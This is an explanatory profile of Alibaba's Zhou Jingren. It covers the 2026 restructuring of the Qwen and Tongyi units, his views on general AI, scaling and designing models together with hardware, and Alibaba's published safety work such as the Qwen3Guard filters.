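| Late 2022 | CTO of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab | Zhou Chang, then Lin Junyang |
| March 2026 | the same | Zhou, standing in for Lin |
| April 2026 | chief AI architect and head of the Tongyi business unit | Zhou |
| June 2026 | chief scientist | Wu, through Token Foundry |
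| September 2026 | chief scientist | Liu Dayiheng, with Wu in charge of the wider unit |

Lin announced on 4 March 2026 that he was stepping down, two days after his team released the small Qwen3.5 models. Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left for ByteDance at about the same time. Binyuan Hui, who led Qwen's programming model, had already gone to Meta.

Caixin reports two disagreements behind Lin's departure. One was about how to divide the work of training. Lin wanted to keep pretraining and post-training closely integrated, while other companies, including ByteDance, were tending to separate them. An integrated team can act quickly on what it learns. If a model keeps failing at chemistry during post-training, for example, the same people can add more chemistry to the pretraining data for the next version. Separate teams can specialise and grow more easily, and they make the company less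 dependent on one leader. TMTPost reports that managers split up teams and hired senior people from outside in order to rely less on individuals.

The other disagreement was about infrastructure. Lin wanted the Qwen team to build and run its training systems more independently. That would have let the team adapt them to its own models, but Alibaba would have risked paying for similar work twice.

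Zhou's position in these disputes is unclear. According to DoNews, he shared Lin's liking for a free research lab and knew that integration had helped Qwen, but he sided with the company's strategy. The profile doesn't give a source for his thinking. If this account is right, one of the most important decisions about how to build Qwen went against Zhou's preference. But he was CTO of the cloud business, so he may have had his own reasons to oppose a separate infrastructure for one team.

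Alibaba told China Daily, in a report carried by EHangzhou, that it had never judged the model team by commercial measures such as daily users. That doesn't address the disputes that Caixin reported. The company also denied a "collective resignation" and described the team as stable. This denial is partly a matter of wording, because several people did leave. DoNews claims that the team lost nearly half its strength overnight, but gives no headcount.

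In an e-mail to staff on 5 March, Wu confirmed that Zhou would continue to lead Tongyi Lab. Zhou also temporarily took over Lin's role, which gave him more direct control of the models than before.

### From Tongyi Lab to Token Foundry

That control lasted about three months. On 16 March Alibaba formed the Alibaba Token Hub, a business group named after the tokens that cloud companies charge for. 林 lists five parts: Tongyi Lab, the business that sells access to models, the Qwen consumer business, a workplace-software division called Wukong, and an AI innovation division. Zhou kept the lab, but it was now part of a group that Wu ran directly.

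On 8 April Wu announced a company-wide technology committee, with himself as chair. Zhou joined it as chief AI architect, and Tongyi Lab became a business unit under him. Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reports that Li Feifei took over as Alibaba Cloud's CTO, responsible for cloud technology and AI infrastructure. He is an Alibaba engineer, not Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose team used Qwen to train reasoning models. Zhou now had a more senior title and a unit devoted to models, but he had given up the job that covered the infrastructure they needed.

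Zhou also lost the model unit on 8 June, when Alibaba merged it with the Future Life Lab, a research group from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry. Wu took direct charge of the new unit. Dou (2026), in *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*, reports that Zheng Bo, chief scientist of the shopping business, would bring in two recent models, one for generating video and one for building interactive digital worlds. Alibaba said the new structure would help its models, apps and cloud services strengthen one another.

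In the same statement, Alibaba called Zhou's appointment as chief scientist a promotion and assigned him to found an AI Future Research Institute. He therefore no longer ran the unit that made Qwen when Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. He may have advised on either decision, but neither is good evidence of what he would have chosen.

### The resignation rumour

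Within days of the announcement, rumours spread that Zhou was leaving altogether. On 13 June TMTPost cited reports that he had submitted his resignation and said Alibaba had not yet responded. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, also carried the story that day. Alibaba told 林 on 14 June that the story was "purely a rumour" and that people were organising to spread it online.

Later events support Alibaba on the main point. On 10 September, Zhou appeared as its chief scientist at a conference in Shanghai, where he and the chief executive of Ant discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. His appearance shows he hadn't left, although he could still have considered leaving or offered to resign.

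Alibaba then gave the vacant job of leading Qwen to Liu Dayiheng, one of its senior AI researchers, according to two employees cited in Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. DoNews dates the formal appointment to 21 September, the day before Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference opened.

The change was more visible at the 2026 conference. A year earlier, Zhou had spent about 50 minutes presenting updates to seven models. This time, according to DoNews, Alibaba divided that part of the programme among four speakers, and Zhou was not listed among the main speakers or on the conference website's guest list. Liu spoke about Qwen and agents. Wu gave the opening speech, as he probably would have anyway, and Yicai's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he named models, chips and the cloud as Alibaba's three priorities.

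### Sidelined, or freed for research?

Some commentators think that Alibaba sidelined Zhou, giving him a grander title each time but less power. DoNews reports that many people in the industry read the June change this way. The commentators link it to Alibaba's priorities, arguing that the company now cares more about selling the use of its models than about research, and so needs managers who can coordinate products and sales. The order of events fits this view. Zhou lost the cloud job in April and the model unit in June, and someone else was leading Qwen by September.

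The other interpretation is that Alibaba freed him to do long-term research. The person familiar with the matter whom 林 quoted described the appointment as recognition of his work and a plan for the future. DoNews also takes this view seriously, comparing the move with Google's use of DeepMind for frontier research and OpenAI's former "superalignment" team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. Neither comparison is very reassuring, because DeepMind's researchers still work on Google's central product, the main Gemini models, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

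DoNews raises another possibility, that Alibaba wanted to stop depending on any single person. Wu would handle strategy and resources, Zhou long-term research, and Liu the daily work on models. That would explain why Alibaba replaced one powerful head of AI with several people, and it fits TMTPost's account of what managers wanted before Lin left.

These are all interpretations of motive, and neither Wu nor Zhou has explained the decision in any detail. More than one could be right, since Alibaba could have wanted more control over Qwen and still valued Zhou as a researcher. Zhou's loss of authority is much clearer than the reason for it. He may still have some influence, because the research he described at VLDB, on more efficient ways to train and run large models, would be directly useful to the Qwen team.

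The institute's budget, staff and share of Alibaba's scarce computing power would be the best evidence of whether the company takes its long-term research seriously or Zhou's title is mostly honorary. As of early December 2026, Alibaba does not appear to have announced the institute's budget or staff, or to have published research under its name. Six months without results means little because frontier research takes time, but the lack of any announced team or budget slightly favours the view that Alibaba sidelined him.

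News about Qwen that autumn mostly concerned people other than Zhou Jingren. In November Wu told investors that Alibaba was using its own chips to train the next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). A week later the Qwen team denied another departure rumour, about Zhou Hao, the former Google DeepMind researcher who had taken over post-training after Yu Bowen left. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that the team planned to sue the publisher, whose article had also got a character in Zhou Hao's name wrong.

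## What does he say about general AI and its safety?

Zhou Jingren treats general AI mainly as an engineering problem. He has said very little in public about its dangers, and most of the documented safety work on Qwen came from the model team or from Alibaba as a company. DoNews notes that he rarely speaks in public, so any account of his views is based on a few interviews and talks.

### What general AI needs

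In April 2025, LatePost asked him how Alibaba meant to reach AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. In Pandaily's translation, he answered that AGI needs several abilities, including multimodality, tool use, support for agents and continual learning. Companies had to research all of these early, he said, because waiting until one was proven would be too late.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its release. If a user tells an ordinary model that its answer about a tax rule is out of date, the model can use the correction for the rest of that conversation. But its parameters stay the same, so the next user gets the old answer. The developer has to train the model again to teach it the new rule permanently.

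Tool use has held up best of the items on Zhou's list. By September 2026 he was on a conference panel about agents that shop and pay on people's behalf. The case for continual learning is less clear, because Alibaba still improves Qwen by releasing new versions, and those have improved quickly without it, especially at coding. Zhou could reply that a model can be very good at programming without being a general intelligence. He could defend multimodality the same way, since the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max is a strong model but can't take in images. Because these replies make his list hard to refute, it is more useful as a guide to what he wanted his lab to work on than as a testable claim about general AI.

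### Is reasoning a new paradigm?

LatePost also asked him about the common view that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, had started a new paradigm. Zhou disagreed, calling reasoning a capability, like multimodality. Its main ingredients, written intermediate steps and reinforcement learning, had existed for years. He thought only a change in how to train base models, the general models that pretraining produces, deserved the word "paradigm". Alibaba had built its reasoning model QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model.

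This is partly a dispute about a word. Zhou is right that reasoning models depend on good base models. But o1 also showed that developers could make a model more accurate by having it write more before it answers, which worked much less reliably with earlier models. Qwen3's thinking budget relies on the same effect. The abstract of Zhou's later VLDB talk, from 2026, suggests that the change was large, because it lists new systems for reinforcement learning among the main demands that agents create.

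He also predicted that hybrid models, which can answer with or without written reasoning, would become an important trend. Less than three months later, the Qwen team dropped the hybrid design and released separate reasoning and quick-answer versions of Qwen3, saying this gave better quality. In August 2025, OpenAI instead released GPT-5, which decides for the user how long to think, partly by sending questions to different models. His prediction has been more accurate about what users want than about how to train a model.

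### Has pretraining reached its limit?

Scaling laws are the measured relationship between the resources that go into training and a model's prediction error. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation, L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the error above L₀. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. The law can therefore hold perfectly while each improvement costs far more than the one before.

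LatePost suggested that the law was slowing down. Its example was Grok 3, which used 200,000 of xAI's chips and beat the previous leader on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, by 1.2%. This is weak evidence because Arena scores have an arbitrary zero point. A 1.2% lead on a score of about 1,400 is 17 points, which means users would prefer Grok 3 in about 52% of comparisons. That lead is small, but it doesn't show how much Grok 3 gained from its extra computation.

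Zhou answered that nobody could simply say pretraining had reached its limit. He accepted that the supply of text was running short, but pointed to large amounts of unused visual data. He also expected gains from merging the stages of training and from new ways of learning.

Alibaba kept scaling. Qwen3.8-Max has about ten times as many parameters as the largest open Qwen3 model, released 16 months earlier. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), Qwen3-Max trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same total Alibaba gave for the smaller Qwen3 models. Alibaba therefore scaled it up by adding parameters rather than data, which fits Zhou's remark about text. Later models improved, so he was probably right that pretraining had further to go. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because Alibaba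 was also improving its post-training.

### Designing models and machines together

Zhou argues most often that a company has to design its models and its computing systems together. In the LatePost interview, he said that engineers used to consider training and inference (running the finished model) separately, but now had to plan each with the other in mind. He explained this most fully in a talk at Columbia University on 21 November 2025, and discussed similar topics at VLDB. *What We Miss When We Talk About AI* (Young, 2025) reports the Columbia talk. The published accounts of both talks identify the problems but give no numbers, so the figures in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named company.

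A model with 2.4 trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 38 terabytes in total, which would fill 480 chips with 80 gigabytes each before the model has processed any text. Engineers therefore train the model in parallel, dividing it over a group of chips and running many such groups on different examples. After each step, the groups add up their corrections for every parameter. As with SCOPE's partial counts, machines can add up corrections locally before sending them across the network. Engineers also try to overlap communication with computation. If a step needs ten seconds of computation and four of communication, a perfect overlap shortens it from 14 seconds to ten.

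**Recovery from faults.** When a machine failed during a SCOPE query, the system reran that machine's part of the job. Training is less forgiving because every step usually needs a result from every group, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Engineers therefore save the state of the model regularly and restart from the last copy. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses more work at each failure. A standard estimate of the best interval is

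T ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 180 minutes, T is about 19 minutes.

**Asynchronous reinforcement learning.** Agents train by attempting tasks, some of which take much longer than others. If eight attempts run at once, seven might take two minutes and one might take twenty. A system that waits for all eight before updating the model leaves its machines idle 79% of the time. An asynchronous system starts new attempts as soon as old ones finish, but the model may have changed several times by the time the long attempt ends, so that result describes an older version. Engineers can discard results that are too old or give them less weight. At Columbia, Zhou described a related problem with released models. Several versions are in use at once, and engineers have to keep the feedback on each version separate so that the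 newest one doesn't learn from outdated results.

**Delay, throughput and cost.** A model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read a large set of parameters from memory. When several users are served together, one read can serve all of them. Suppose a machine gives a single user 50 tokens a second. With 32 users it might give each of them only 25, but it produces 800 in total, so each token costs a sixteenth as much. A person waiting for a reply may want the first arrangement, while a company processing a million documents overnight wants the second. Engineers can also compress the model, use more machines or limit the length of answers. Zhou said that large companies use automated tools to try thousands of combinations of these choices.

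This is also why he was sceptical of DeepSeek's 2025 calculation that selling access to its models could earn 545% more than the computing cost. Zhou praised DeepSeek's engineering but called the calculation idealised, because a cloud company can't turn customers away or give them worse service at busy times. He was then the technology chief of a cloud company, so he had an interest in saying this. But the point is sound, because a provider that guarantees quick answers at the busiest hour has to pay for machines it doesn't need at night.

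Good evidence supports designing models around their hardware. According to KrASIA, Qwen3-Next, which uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, cost over 90% less to train than dense models of similar performance. It is less clear that one company has to own both the models and a public cloud. DeepSeek built R1 on its own cluster without selling general cloud services, and Moonshot, which is not a large cloud provider, made the strongest open model of mid-2026. Zhou's argument is therefore stronger as engineering advice than as a reason to prefer Alibaba.

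Young's report ends by paraphrasing Zhou as saying that smarter systems, not smarter algorithms, will shape the future of AI. This goes further than Zhou did two months earlier, when he said that superintelligence would require better algorithms, among other things.

### Superintelligence at the 2025 Apsara Conference

He said this at the Apsara Conference on 24 September 2025, where Eddie Wu said the company's goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI beyond human level. Wu described three stages on the way to ASI. In the first, AI learns to reason from humanity's recorded knowledge. In the second, it uses tools and writes programs to assist people, and Wu placed the industry roughly at this stage. In the third, it connects to raw data from the physical world, learns by itself and eventually surpasses humans.

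The three stages are Wu's, although articles about the conference often put them next to Zhou's comments. According to 李, Zhou told reporters who asked about the next stage that the hard part was getting models to learn and evolve by themselves. He said models were already very good at code and mathematics, but continual learning and learning from feedback would need breakthroughs in architecture, algorithms and systems. He named memory, combining different kinds of input, and energy use as the main challenges. DoNews quotes a similar answer from the group interview, in which he added that nobody had yet seen the upper limit of AI models.

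Zhou largely agrees with Wu's description of the third stage about what is missing. But while Wu described an end point, Zhou listed unsolved problems and gave no date for solving them. He also seems to have expected gradual progress. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud Chief Technology Officer Zhou Jingren* (2025) reports that he placed large models in a "middle stage" and preferred steady releases to holding back work for one big advance.

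In January 2026 Zhou was more specific about speed, saying on a CCTV programme translated by Geopolitechs that AI capabilities were "almost doubling every six months" and that AI might be part of nearly every aspect of daily life within five years. Ten doublings in five years would be a thousandfold increase, but he didn't say what was doubling. Test scores can't double for long, because they stop at 100%. The research group METR uses a clearer measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and found in 2025 that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Zhou gave no evidence for his figure, but it is close enough to METR's to be a reasonable rough estimate. He also described the goal of the current wave as AI that comes increasingly close to human intelligence, a more modest aim than the one Wu had set four months earlier.

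### What he has said about safety

Zhou has said little publicly about AI safety. In the published accounts of his main interviews and talks since April 2025, he takes no position on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), misuse, losing control of advanced AI, or regulation.

| Date | Occasion | Closest remark to safety |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | LatePost interview | Business customers need a stable and secure cloud service |
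| September 2025 | Apsara Conference interviews | None reported |
| November 2025 | Columbia talk | None reported |
| January 2026 | CCTV discussion | A few technology giants could end up controlling advanced AI |
| September 2026 | Bund Conference, Shanghai | Understanding what a user intends is a job for the whole agent system |

The CCTV remark is the only one in which he names a danger of AI to society, and he made it while explaining why Alibaba releases open models. When he spoke later in the programme of feeling a responsibility, he meant providing infrastructure and turning AI into something productive.

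Zhou's remark at the Bund Conference is closer to a safety question. The panel discussed agents that take part in transactions, where a misunderstanding can cost the user money. Zhou said that working out a user's intent was not the model's job alone. DoNews' *从外滩大会看 AI 新经济* (2026) adds that the surrounding system has to connect the model with tools, permissions and safety mechanisms. This part is not in quotation marks, so the words may be the columnist's own.

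Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, dealt with safety much more directly on the same panel. 凤凰网's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅* (2026) reports his proposals that users should state what an agent may do, and that someone should verify the agent's identity and test its abilities. He also said payment systems need protection against fraud and records that show who was at fault if something goes wrong. For example, if an agent orders ten phones instead of one, the records should show whether the user, the agent or the shop made the mistake. The report doesn't record whether Zhou agreed with these proposals.

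In his talks, Zhou often speaks of the reliability of machines, meaning that a service keeps running when chips fail and answers within the promised time. This kind of reliability doesn't include safety, since a reliable service could still give someone instructions for making a weapon.

The record doesn't show whether Zhou worries about AI risk. He may have strong views that he doesn't share, or he may think about it very little. Interviewers also gave him few openings to discuss it. LatePost's published interview, drawn from a three-hour conversation, includes no question about AI risk, and CCTV's host asked the guests how to make the transformation move faster. Other people's statements don't establish his views either. Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba's chief executive, was speaking for himself and the company when he said in a 2023 speech that braking for security mattered as much as accelerating,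 as reported in South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s AI development could be stop-and-go*.

### Safety work at the company

The Qwen team tested its models for safety while Zhou ran the lab, but it published little about the most serious risks. For its 2024 report on Qwen2, the team measured how often the model gave harmful answers to prompts in several languages about illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy. The 72-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4 and clearly better than Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The Qwen model did worst on pornography, giving harmful answers to nearly 23% of those prompts. The Qwen3 report a year later had no comparable section. Neither report included tests of whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or might resist human control.

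The team's most substantial published safety work is Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models from September 2025 that read users' questions and a model's answers and flag harmful text. Most earlier filters sorted text into safe and unsafe, which causes problems because companies draw the line differently. A children's education service might block a frank answer about drugs that a medical service would allow. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which each company can handle as it chooses.

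The team trained some filters to be strict and others to be lenient, and labelled examples controversial when the two kinds disagreed. The training set had about 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a complete text, while another checks each token as the main model produces it, so it can stop a dangerous answer after the first sentence.

The team also used the filter to provide rewards in further training of a small Qwen3 model. On prompts written to get round safeguards, a separate filter called WildGuard classified roughly 60% of the model's answers as safe before this training and more than 95% afterwards. A larger Qwen model gave a lower figure, about 85%. The improvement is large on either measure, but both measures relied on AI models, which could miss the same unsafe answers. Alibaba can run a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads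 Qwen can choose not to install one.

The Qwen3Guard report lists Zhou among its many authors, though, as with M6, this doesn't show what he did himself. His lab did put people and computing power into the problem.

Other parts of Alibaba worked on safety too. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Lin and Zhang's talk *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI* presented Alibaba Cloud's tools for detecting security problems at each stage from preparing data to running a model. Alibaba and a Tsinghua University institute acknowledged in a draft paper on global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, that AI brings shared challenges of ethics, order and safety. In December 2024 Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks,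 protect data and be more open about what their models can do.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D-minus in its AI Safety Index, the lowest grade of the eight companies it covered. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C-plus. A panel of experts graded the companies on risk assessment, current harms from their products, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI beyond human level, governance, and how much they disclose.

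The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests its models privately can score badly. The grade is better evidence that Alibaba disclosed little than that Qwen was unusually dangerous. But disclosure matters more for a company that releases weights, because it can't recall them. Zhou headed the lab at the time and shares responsibility for what it did and didn't publish, although there is no public evidence of who decided to leave those tests out of its reports.
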